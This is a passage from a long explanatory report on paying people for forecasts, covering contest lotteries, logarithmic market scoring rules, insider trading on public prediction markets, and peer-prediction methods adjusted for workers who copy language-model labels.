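where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. If η is small enough, one answer changes an entrant's chance almost in proportion to its score, so the entrant has little to gain by misreporting. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η away from what the entrant believes is a mistake, whatever the rivals do. The number of questions now has to grow only with log *n*.

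Their formulas give the number of questions that is always enough for a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's:

| Method | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Top score wins, if everyone is honest | about 1,500 | about 2,400 |
| One weighted draw at the end | about 166,000 | about 258,000 |
| A draw on each question | about 444,000 | about 68 million |

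These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest would need fewer. But in a short contest, the weighted draw gives better forecasters little advantage. The figures in the table use an η of 0.0025, which keeps sensible reports within one percentage point of belief. With that η, after 100 questions, an entrant whose average Brier score is 0.05 better than a rival's, which is a large lead, is only 1.3% more likely to win than that rival. A larger η favours the leader more but permits more exaggeration.

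In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of draw. One reason is that organisers want the result to follow from the forecasts. *WOMAC* proposes a method without a lottery, which removes much of the luck by scoring entrants against the average forecast of their most accurate peers instead of against the outcome. In two sets of real forecasts, including some from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the new scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

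Scoring forecasters by how close they come to the average of the best peers is a poor way to draw out private information. If those peers average 30% and a manager with inside knowledge says 80%, the manager gets a bad score even if the event happens. If the peers all consult the same AI model, the surest way to score well is to copy the model's forecast.

### What an organiser can do instead

The simplest solution is to divide the prize instead of drawing lots for it. The company can use the one-question formula to give each entrant a share of the $10,000. The payments always add up to the full amount, and nobody loses money. If 99 people report 70% and the manager correctly believes 94%, the manager's expected payment is $105.76, and everyone else's is slightly less than $100. The extra $5.76 is a weak reward for valuable knowledge. With only five entrants, the manager would expect $2,115,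 about $115 more than an equal share, so it makes sense to invite only the few people likely to know something.

The organiser can instead hold a draw in which each entrant's chance of winning equals the share of the prize they would have received. The expected payments are the same, but one person receives the whole $10,000. A draw suits a company that needs a prize for publicity, or whose managers would otherwise shade their forecasts to avoid risk. Giving the prize to the top scorer makes more sense when the aim is to identify a good forecaster and there are a thousand or more independent questions. Even then, the organiser should collect all the forecasts before any question resolves, or at least hide the standings, so that entrants don't know whether they are ahead.

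An organiser could also offer a separate prize for improving the machine forecast. This solves the clustering problem because copying the model earns nothing. If the organiser ranks people by combination value, forecasters also gain nothing by exaggerating all their disagreements with the model by the same factor, because the calculation scales them back down.

But that ranking rewards long shots. Suppose an entrant copies the model on 99 questions and disagrees on one, where the model's forecast is 20% and the event happens. The entrant's combination value over the 100 questions is 0.0064, more than twice what the useful person in the earlier example contributed. Splitting the contribution money in proportion to relative scores is safer than giving it all to the top-ranked entrant.

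### Signs of exaggeration

If events that entrants put at 95% happen only 80% of the time, the entrants may be exaggerating to win the prize, or they may be overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler warn that well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident when they exaggerate like this, so the organiser needs other evidence to tell which is happening.

Timing can help, because people just behind the leaders have a reason to make more extreme forecasts near the end, and leaders have a reason to make more cautious ones. *Who has the best probabilities* describes both in football forecasting contests at the University of York. Niall MacKay, who wrote the paper, was leading the 2010 contest with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been copying throughout. MacKay won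 by 0.002 on the average Brier score, about a tenth of the margin that would have ruled out luck. After the contest switched to the log score, some players gambled everything on the last matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

Distorted reports are easier to detect when entrants share a machine forecast. If most entrants have consulted it and know little else, honest reports should form a large cluster at or near it. A gap there, with groups of reports on either side or at the highest and lowest permitted values, suggests that people are trying to stand out, as does one person using two permitted entries to bet in opposite directions.

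The most reliable way to test whether a top prize distorts forecasts is to randomly assign entrants either to compete for one or to receive a share of the prize money based on their scores, and to give both groups the same questions. If the forecasts from the group competing for the top prize are more extreme and less well calibrated, the prize is probably the cause.

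## Letting people trade against the model's forecast

Under a market scoring rule, each trader changes the current forecast and earns money if the change improves it or loses money if the change makes it worse. If five managers have heard that the supplier dropped its night shift, the first to trade moves the forecast to 80%, and the other four have nothing left to correct.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) introduced these rules partly because ordinary betting markets work badly with few traders. A bet needs two people who want opposite sides of it, and a factory may have only one person who wants to bet on a castings order. Under these rules, that person trades with a program called a market maker, which always quotes a price.

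### How the market maker sets its price

The market maker sells two kinds of share. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If *y* and *n* are the numbers sold so far, the logarithmic version of the rule uses the cost function

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

Each trader pays the value of *C* after the trade minus its value before. The price of a tiny purchase of yes shares is

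e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

which also serves as the market's probability for the event. Buying yes shares raises it, and buying no shares lowers it.

With no shares sold, the price would be 50%. To open at a machine forecast of 60%, the company starts the count of yes shares at *b* ln(0.6/0.4), as if someone had already bought them. With *b* = 100, that is 40.55 shares. A trader who thinks the probability is 80% then buys until the price reaches 80%.

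| | Yes shares | Price | Cost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 40.55 | 60% | $91.63 |
| After the trade | 138.63 | 80% | $160.94 |
| Difference | 98.08 | | $69.31 |

The trader pays $69.31 for 98.08 shares, or about 71 cents each. If the event happens, the shares pay $98.08, for a profit of $28.77. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $69.31. These are the same gains and losses as under a relative log score at $100 per nat. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader's profit is always the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one. Someone who trades only once therefore does best to move the price to the probability they believe is right.

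The parameter *b* sets the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can trade before the price moves far. With *b* = 10, moving the price from 60% to 80% takes only 9.81 shares and the stakes are a tenth of what they are with *b* = 100, so a manager may not bother to trade. A large *b* limits how far people with little money can move the price. With *b* = 100, a manager who has $20 can move it only from 60% to 67%, and the company can't tell this manager from a richer one who believes 67%.

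### The most the company can lose

Suppose a second trader thinks 80% is too high and moves the price to 70%. If the event happens, the first trader gains $28.77 and the second loses $13.35, so the company pays the difference of $15.42. It would have paid the same to one person who had moved the price straight from 60% to 70%. The steps in between cancel out, and the company's loss is

*b* ln(closing probability ÷ opening probability),

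using the probabilities of whichever outcome occurs. *LOPMM* (2026) derives this formula for any opening price. The closing probability can't exceed 100%, so from an opening price of 60% the company can lose at most 100 ln(1/0.6), or $51.08, if the event happens, and 100 ln(1/0.4), or $91.63, if it doesn't.

These amounts cap what the company pays for information, no matter how many people trade or how much they know. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that asking a group costs no more than asking one person.

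If events with a 60% forecast happen 60% of the time, the cap averages $67.30. For the castings orders, which open at 20%, it averages about $50, so 480 orders a year would cost at most about $24,000 on average. Managers who knew as much as the plant manager would collect a little under half of that. The cap varies much more with the outcome when the model is confident. When the market opens at 95%, the company can lose up to $5.13 if the event happens and up to $299.57 if it doesn't. A model that is often confidently wrong therefore makes the market expensive, and some of the money goes to people who have noticed only that the model is overconfident.

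The company could lower the cap by choosing a smaller *b*, but that reduces the reward for information. Other formulas have the same trade-off. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) shows that with a fixed worst-case loss, a market maker can offer more liquidity at some prices only by offering less at others.

### Trading early, waiting or misleading

A trader who can trade more than once may do better by hiding information for a while. Whether hiding it helps depends on how the trader's information relates to other traders' information. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls two pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more.

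Suppose the manager and a driver have each noticed a different sign of whether an order will be late. Each sign is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the machine forecasts a 50% chance that the order will be late. The signs are substitutes because the second mostly confirms the first, so whoever trades first makes most of the profit.

Now suppose an order will be late only if the supplier has both dropped its night shift and run short of metal. Each problem has an independent 50% chance, so the machine forecast is 25%. The manager knows about the shift and a buyer knows about the metal. These facts are complements, and whoever trades second can combine them to move the price all the way to 0 or 100%.

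| Information | Expected profit from trading first | Expected profit from trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent warning signs | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| Two facts that matter only together | $21.58 | $34.66 |

(Both rows use *b* = 100.) Chen and Waggoner prove that traders rush to reveal what they know if their pieces of information are substitutes in a suitably strong sense, and delay as long as possible if the pieces are complements. Delay could hurt a factory, since the manager and the buyer might each wait for the other until it was too late to order from anyone else.

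Many cases fit neither description, and in those misleading other traders can be profitable. Suppose the price is 60% and the manager believes 80%. The manager first pushes the price down to 40%. A clerk takes this as evidence against the event and pushes the price to 30%, and the manager then buys until it reaches 80%. The manager expects to make $29.08, compared with $9.15 for trading honestly, and the whole difference comes from the clerk. The trick gains nothing if no one reacts, and loses money if someone else corrects the price first.

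Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, proposes discounting, which gives less weight to the scores of later predictions. A steep enough discount makes people reveal their information truthfully and at once, unless one person's information and the outcome together determine exactly what the other person knows. Ban also finds a reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score. When two traders have normally distributed information, the log score encourages prompt honesty if the correlation between their information is low, but the Brier score never does if they can trade repeatedly.

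A simpler option for a company with a handful of traders is to give each person one turn, in an order the company chooses, so that nobody has a later trade to profit from. But a manager who learns something the following week then has no way to report it.

### When the machine may know more

A manager may also refuse to trade at all. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) cites a 1982 proof by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade with one another, because anyone offered a bet would wonder what the other side knew. People still trade in real markets partly because some do it for fun or out of loyalty, and better-informed traders profit from them.

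In the company's market, the subsidy replaces those people, because the market maker is willing to lose money to anyone who has information the model lacks. But the manager still has to judge whether the model lacks it. A manager whose own evidence points to 80% might settle on 62% because the model may already have been given the news about the night shift, expect to earn 8 cents, and decide not to trade. That is the right decision if the forecast already reflects the news, but otherwise the market misses the manager's information. Telling managers what information the model was given therefore matters as much here as it does when the company asks for an adjustment.

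Once trading has opened, the model should trade only on new evidence. If it keeps moving the price back to 60% because its forecast differs from the manager's, the manager can buy again each time. The model's losses then add to the market maker's, and the cap no longer limits the total.

### Markets compared with scored polls

The best experimental comparison of markets and polls comes from an earlier IARPA forecasting tournament, held from 2011 to 2015. In two of its seasons, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade with one another or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores, a method they call a prediction poll. According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll's forecasts on the 261 events. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts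 and accurate forecasters, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, puts the advantage at 10 to 20% less error.

That market had no automated market maker. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later season in which about 1,300 people traded either with one another or under Hanson's rule. Over 147 questions, Hanson's market had a Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the market in which people traded with one another. (The scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.) The 14% improvement was most noticeable on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, as expected from Hanson's argument about small markets.

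In the final season, the researchers compared Hanson's market with team polls on 136 questions:

| Forecasters | Hanson's market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Top 2% in an earlier season | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The difference between the market and the poll was not statistically significant. Choosing better forecasters lowered the score by about 0.045, three times the estimated effect of switching from a market to a poll. Part of the elite poll's small lead came from recalibration, since making the elite market's prices more extreme with the same formula improved its score to 0.161.

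Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had traders state a probability before placing each order. On 113 questions, the market prices scored 0.227 and the traders' stated probabilities, weighted and recalibrated, scored 0.210 (lower is better), a difference that could be chance. Averaging the prices with these probabilities also scored 0.210, which was significantly better than the prices alone. The prices therefore did not reflect everything the traders believed, so a company that runs a market should also ask its traders for probabilities.

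These participants were mostly forecasting geopolitics from public sources, using play money, before language models could make such forecasts. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people with private information.

### Markets inside companies

The market maker would be even more useful in company markets than in the tournament, because company markets often have few potential traders. A typical tournament question attracted about 80 people, while a question about a castings order might attract five.

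Employees may also care more about what the company does with the forecast than about the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of someone misreporting demand for a product to steer research money towards their own division. Suppose the company orders backup castings whenever the forecast reaches 50%. The plant manager believes the probability is 45% but wants a backup anyway. At *b* = 100, moving the price to 50% instead of 45% costs the manager only 50 cents on average, which is probably less than the backup is worth to them.

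Boutilier proposes subtracting the decision's value to the expert from the payment. If a backup is worth $40 to the manager, the company pays $40 less whenever it orders one, and the manager again does best by reporting honestly. But the company has to know the $40 figure. Boutilier shows that a company that knows only a range can limit misreporting by penalising errors more heavily near the forecasts where its decision would change.

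### Who supplies the information in public markets

Public prediction markets are now far larger than any company's internal market. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts their 2025 trading volume at nearly $64 billion. The two best-known are Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain.

A small minority of traders seems to supply most of the information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. The researchers used a randomization test to separate skill from luck, and classed 3.14% of accounts as an informed minority responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that most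 accounts generate most of the volume but don't improve accuracy, and that their losses pay the informed minority. *Wisdom of a Few?* by LeCompte reports that 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled when the researchers tested them on other data. That is far above 3%, but too low for the test to reliably identify an individual expert.

Crane and Strumpf found similar concentration on Kalshi before the 2024 US election. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns.

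Their comparison of accuracy is less convincing than it looks. In the national race, the main markets had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better), and the three leading polling models scored 0.241 to 0.252. But always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and the markets' scores correspond to giving Donald Trump a little under a 60% chance. One election can't show which of those two forecasts was right. The results from 24 House races, where people traded less than $250,000 in total, are more useful for a company. A polling model beat Kalshi there, scoring 0.192 against 0.241. Without a subsidy, small markets give informed people little reason to trade.

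AI systems now compete for the profits from public information. A startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and others were running similar systems. This is one founder's account, but it fits the rise of AI forecasters. This competition leaves people trading mainly on private information, which they sometimes have no right to use.

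### Insider trading and confidential information

On 28 February 2026, hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran, six new Polymarket accounts bought shares that paid out if the US struck by that day, and went on to make about $1.2 million. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one of these accounts began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. In January, another account had made a profit of about $485,000 by betting $38,500 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

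Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, profitable and concentrated on one side. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, with a win rate of 69.9% and total profits of about $143 million. The high win rate is partly a result of selecting for profitable bets, and they concede that some of the patterns may be coincidence. They still consider $143 million an underestimate, because the screen leaves out small bets and people who hide their trading.

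Insiders can move prices a great deal in a single market. Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and went quiet after it. crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but in too few markets to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. The test for skill misses such people because it requires at least ten events. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that the test classed three accounts that made over $630,000 on Maduro as lucky. US prosecutors have since charged an alleged informed trader who, according to the paper, is highly likely to have owned one of the three. The test would also class a plant manager with one decisive piece of news as lucky.

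As Mitts and Ofir described it in March 2026, US law was poorly suited to dealing with insider trading on event contracts. The main insider-trading doctrines apply to securities, and most event contracts probably aren't securities. The commodities regulator's anti-fraud rule covers them, but it permits trading on lawfully obtained information if there is no deception. Mitts and Ofir want regulators to extend the rule to anyone who breaches a duty of confidentiality, such as a soldier who trades on classified plans.

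Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, points out that insiders' bets are one of the advantages of these markets as forecasting tools, but also calls the bets "ethically repulsive". Both are true of the Iran trades, which made the price more accurate but took money from people who could not have known. A visible price jump before a secret attack could also warn its target.

A company's own market avoids the unfairness to other traders if the company supplies the money and employees trade only with the market maker. The company is also entitled to much of what its managers know, but it shouldn't pay a manager for secrets that a supplier's employee had promised to keep. If either firm's shares trade on a stock exchange, the internal market's price might be inside information, and showing it to every employee would spread that information.

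Traders may also be able to cause the event. Someone holding 98 yes shares collects $98 if the order is late, and a plant manager could make it late by sending the paperwork a week after it was due. The company should exclude people who control the outcome from trading on it. It also shouldn't give anyone a reason to withhold an urgent warning until trading opens, so it could let managers report news at any time and treat each report as a trade at the price at that moment.

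### When a scored poll is the better choice

Even when a market and a poll are equally accurate in a tournament, the choice between them still matters, because a market has to show people the current price, while a poll can hide the machine forecast until they have answered.

Polls are also better than markets at identifying good forecasters. In the IARPA tournament, the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, probably because a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings. Poll participants don't have to learn to trade or decide how much to stake, a decision Atanasov found that traders often get wrong.

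A market makes more sense than a poll when dozens of people hold overlapping information, news arrives every day and the company wants an up-to-date forecast at a capped cost. The market also needs an event that somebody will eventually check, unless its payouts depend on other people's answers. With five managers and one order a month, the company should use a poll, pay managers by relative score and check whether they rely on the same sources.

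## Paying for answers that cannot be checked

Scored polls and ordinary markets both depend on somebody finding out what happened, and for some questions nobody ever will. The company might ask whether last month's castings would have been late if it hadn't paid the supplier in advance, or whether the workshop shown in a set of photographs is safe. Other answers come too late to motivate anyone, such as whether the supplier will still be in business in 2050. And sometimes the people answering control the outcome. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a committee member who can veto an applicant and so can always make her low rating come true.

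Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, with no known truth to check against. It works only if people have some evidence in common, so it is an awkward way to collect information that only one person, such as a plant manager, has.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Suppose two buyers visit the same supplier on different days. Half of all suppliers are good. Buyers are satisfied after 85% of visits to good suppliers and 45% of visits to bad ones. (These probabilities come from Miller and colleagues' example about product reviews.) A dissatisfied buyer thinks the supplier is probably bad, but the other buyer still has a 54% chance of having been satisfied. If the company pays the two buyers when their reports agree, the dissatisfied buyer does best by claiming to be satisfied.

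Miller and colleagues avoid this by turning each buyer's answer into a forecast of the other buyer's answer and scoring the forecast. The company converts an answer of "dissatisfied" into a 54% forecast that the other buyer will say "satisfied", and an answer of "satisfied" into a 71% forecast. The table shows the log scores for a buyer who was in fact dissatisfied.

| Answer | Score if the other says "satisfied" | Score if the other says "dissatisfied" | Expected score |
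|---|---|---|---|
| "Dissatisfied" | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| "Satisfied" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.76 |

An honest answer gives the buyer the highest expected score because the log score is proper and the forecast the company calculates from that answer is exactly what the buyer believes. The company can add a constant so that nobody loses money, and multiply the scores by enough to cover the cost of the visit.

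Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, which means that neither buyer gains by lying as long as the other is honest. But always saying "satisfied" is an equilibrium too. If one buyer always says it, the other does best to say it as well, and both score −0.34 every time. Honest buyers average −0.63, and they also have to make the trip. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question, any payment rule that collects only their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more and reveals nothing.

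Experiments have given mixed results on how often people find the empty equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence that it matters compelling, but they also mention a study in which it caused no trouble, perhaps because the task had many possible answers and people couldn't easily settle on one. Miller and colleagues suggest deducting each person's payment from another person's, which requires at least three people. The payments then add up to zero, so the whole group can't profit by colluding. The company can also wait until all the answers are in before randomly choosing which ones to compare.

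A more basic weakness of the method is that the company must know the 85%, the 45% and the share of good suppliers, and the buyers must agree with those numbers. A company with a long history of ratings can estimate them. But suppose one buyer knows that the other is an old friend of the supplier's owner. The first buyer then expects the other to say "satisfied" whatever the workshop looked like, and has a reason to say it too. Miller and colleagues compare this to an economic model of "yes men", who report what they think the boss will think. If the second opinion comes from the boss, no scoring rule can fully separate what an employee saw from what the employee expects the boss to say.

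### Answers that are more common than people expected

The company doesn't need to know these probabilities if it asks people to supply them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. Let *s*ₖ be the share of people who choose answer *k*, let *g*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and let *q*ₖ be one person's own prediction. A person who chooses answer *k* scores

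ln(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ),

where α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses and the sum runs over all the answers. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted. The second is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, and it is zero for a perfect prediction.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates this with the question of which US state is closest to Africa, although anybody with a globe could check the answer. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Suppose 30% of people say Maine when the crowd predicted 15%. Everyone who said Maine earns ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and everyone who said Florida earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. If α is 1, a person who predicted that 20% would say Maine loses 0.03 on the second term, while one who predicted 5% loses 0.32.

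People who share the same starting beliefs should each treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. In the supplier example, a dissatisfied buyer expects 46% of a large group of buyers to be dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers will predict only 29%, which pulls the group's average prediction below 46%. The dissatisfied buyer therefore expects "dissatisfied" to be more common than the group predicts. This buyer expects to earn about 0.15 on the first term for the honest answer and −0.19 for the false one, even though they expect "satisfied" to be the more popular answer.

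If everybody gives the same answer and predicts that everybody will, they all score zero. When α is 1, the scores across the group always add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't profit from any scheme, though a clique might still profit at the others' expense. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Frank and colleagues, which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. The method needs a large crowd because the argument for it assumes that one person's answer barely changes the shares, so five plant managers would be too few.

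The same two questions can also help the company choose an answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that most exceeds its predicted share, even if a majority chose something else. Here it picks Maine. People who know about Maine usually expect others to say Florida, and people who say Florida rarely think of Maine, so Maine's predicted share is low. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

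Kong and Schoenebeck mention a comparison by Riley that found cases where majority voting beats the surprisingly popular rule, and cases where it does worse. The majority could win when a false belief is more common than people expect. If 30% of purchasing staff believe a false rumour that a supplier is bankrupt, and their colleagues think only 15% have heard it, the surprisingly popular rule would choose the rumour over the majority's correct answer.

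### Comparing agreement across many questions

Asking people to predict each other's answers is tedious, and many people are bad at it. If they answer many similar questions, the company can do without the predictions. Suppose it pays workers to look at photographs of suppliers' workshops and label each one safe or unsafe. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, took on the problem that an organiser in this position can observe neither the truth nor how hard anyone worked. Their payment rule, as Shnayder and colleagues describe it, compares two workers as follows:

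1. Pay 1 if the two workers gave the same label to the same photograph.
2. Take one label from each worker on two other, different photographs, and subtract 1 if those labels match.
3. Don't tell the workers beforehand which photographs will count for which step.

On average, a worker's score is how often that worker and another give the same photograph the same label, minus how often their labels would match by chance. Two workers who label everything safe score zero, because their labels always match, even on different photographs.

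Suppose 80% of the workshops are safe and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of the photographs. Each says "safe" 68% of the time, so their labels on different photographs agree 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56.5%, of the time. Their score is the difference between the two rates, about 0.115. If either worker substitutes random labels, they agree less often on the same photograph and both score lower.

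The rule needs only two people and three photographs, and the company doesn't have to know how accurate anyone is. But it does have to assume that the photographs are alike in difficulty and independent of one another, and that one worker's "safe" makes the other's more likely. With more than two possible answers, this last assumption often fails. When one student gives an essay 3 out of 5, another student can also become more likely to give it a 4. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online teaching platform don't satisfy the assumption. Their correlated agreement mechanism therefore counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance, so a 3 and a 4 might count as a match. The organiser needs to know only which pairs of answers go together, and can estimate that from the answers if there are enough of them. *The Limits of Multi-task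 Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a version for two people that needs only two tasks instead of three.

Kong and Schoenebeck explain such rules with mutual information, a measure of how much one person's answers reveal about another's. A worker who knows only what the photograph shows can't increase this quantity by altering an answer, because doing so can lose information about the other worker's answer but never add any. Workers therefore do best by reporting what they saw. This argument fails once they have a second, easier source of answers.

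### When the workers copy the same model

Suppose both workers stop looking at the photographs and copy a model's labels instead. The model labels 80% of the photographs safe.

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same photograph | Agree on different photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Honest | 68% | 56% | 0.115 |
| Copy the same model | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

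The copiers earn almost three times as much as the honest workers for information the company could have generated itself. The calculation doesn't involve the model's accuracy, so two workers who copied labels from the same random-number list would earn just as much.

Whether one worker scores higher by copying the model while the other stays honest does depend on the model's accuracy. If the model labels 90% of the safe workshops and 40% of the unsafe ones as safe, a lone copier scores 0.096, less than the 0.115 an honest worker scores, so honesty is still an equilibrium. If a better model labels 95% of the safe workshops and 20% of the unsafe ones as safe, the lone copier scores 0.144. Honesty is then no longer an equilibrium, and the workers can end up copying without colluding.

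Economists and computer scientists knew about this failure before language models made it easier. Kong and Schoenebeck describe students grading essays, half of which are good. A student who reads an essay properly judges it correctly only 70% of the time. A quick look at the grammar shows with 90% accuracy whether the essay is well written, and good writing usually goes with good content. Length has nothing to do with quality, but anyone can judge it perfectly. With these numbers, the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule gives a score of 0.08 to graders who read the essays, 0.32 to those who check the grammar, and 0.5 to those who look only at the length.

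One remedy is to check a random sample of answers against the truth, an idea Shnayder and colleagues credit to Gao and co-authors. Some questions can't be checked this way, and the company would still have to use a relative score on the sample, because paying for plain accuracy rewards copying.

### Scoring within each of the model's answers

If the company can run the model too, it can remove the part of the agreement that the model explains. It splits the photographs into those the model labelled safe and those it labelled unsafe, then calculates the agreement score within each group. The copiers give the same answer for every photograph in a group, so they agree as often on different photographs as on the same one and score zero.

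The honest workers keep a positive score because they sometimes agree with each other that the model is wrong. With the weaker of the two models described above, 90% of the workshops in the "safe" group really are safe, compared with 40% in the other group. The honest workers score 0.065 in the first group and 0.173 in the second, for an average of 0.086 over all the photographs. With the better model, the average falls to 0.050, so this rule, like a relative score, pays people less as the model improves.

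Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed this method for crowdsourcing, where copying is already common. They cite a study in which as many as 40% of the workers on one platform used language models to summarise text. They used two sets of human labels. In one, five workers each judged whether 3,459 social-media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people said which of two chatbot answers they preferred for each of 10,461 questions.

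The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label. They measured how well each scoring rule separated the cheaters from the original workers. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

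| What people judged | Plain agreement | Agreement minus chance | Agreement minus chance, within each GPT-4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Separating the questions by GPT-4's answer made little difference on the comments but helped a great deal on the preferences, where it also prevented the worst failures. In the worst tenth of trials on the preference data, subtracting chance agreement alone scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not. The new rule scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth. The company doesn't need GPT-4's answer to every question, since in most of the tests answers to half of them were enough for the new rule to beat the older one.

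The main difficulty is that the company must guess which model people are copying. Suppose both workers use a chatbot that labels 95% of the photographs in the company's "safe" group as safe, along with 20% of those in its "unsafe" group. Its labels match those of the company's model on 92% of the photographs, yet the copiers now score 0.14, well above the honest workers' 0.086. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their data. When cheaters used a different model from the organiser's, their answers often still had a good deal in common with human answers after the correction. The researchers suggest scoring each worker against every model that people are likely to use and keeping the lowest score.

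Even two runs of the same model had some correlation that a third run didn't explain. The data did support a weaker condition. Once the organiser allows for a model's answers, two people have more in common with each other than that model has with either of them. This is enough to discourage people from copying or guessing on some of the questions. It doesn't rule out subtler cheating, such as looking at the photograph, asking the chatbot and saying "unsafe" if either gives a reason to.

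The cheaters were also simulated, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models. Zhang and colleagues warn that once models clearly outperform people, any remaining agreement between people may reflect shared mistakes. For example, two workers who both assume that a tidy workshop must be safe would be paid for agreeing. The rule detects agreement that the model doesn't account for, but the company still has to decide whether that agreement is likely to reflect knowledge.

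### Asking skilled forecasters to predict one another

Karger and colleagues wanted forecasts of a policy's effects, which are hard to get even from a market. If forecasters expect more Covid deaths with a mask mandate than without one, they may only mean that governments impose mandates when things are going badly. A better question is how many people would die if the mandate took effect immediately and nothing else changed. But nobody can check the answer for policies that a government doesn't adopt.

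Reciprocal scoring divides people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

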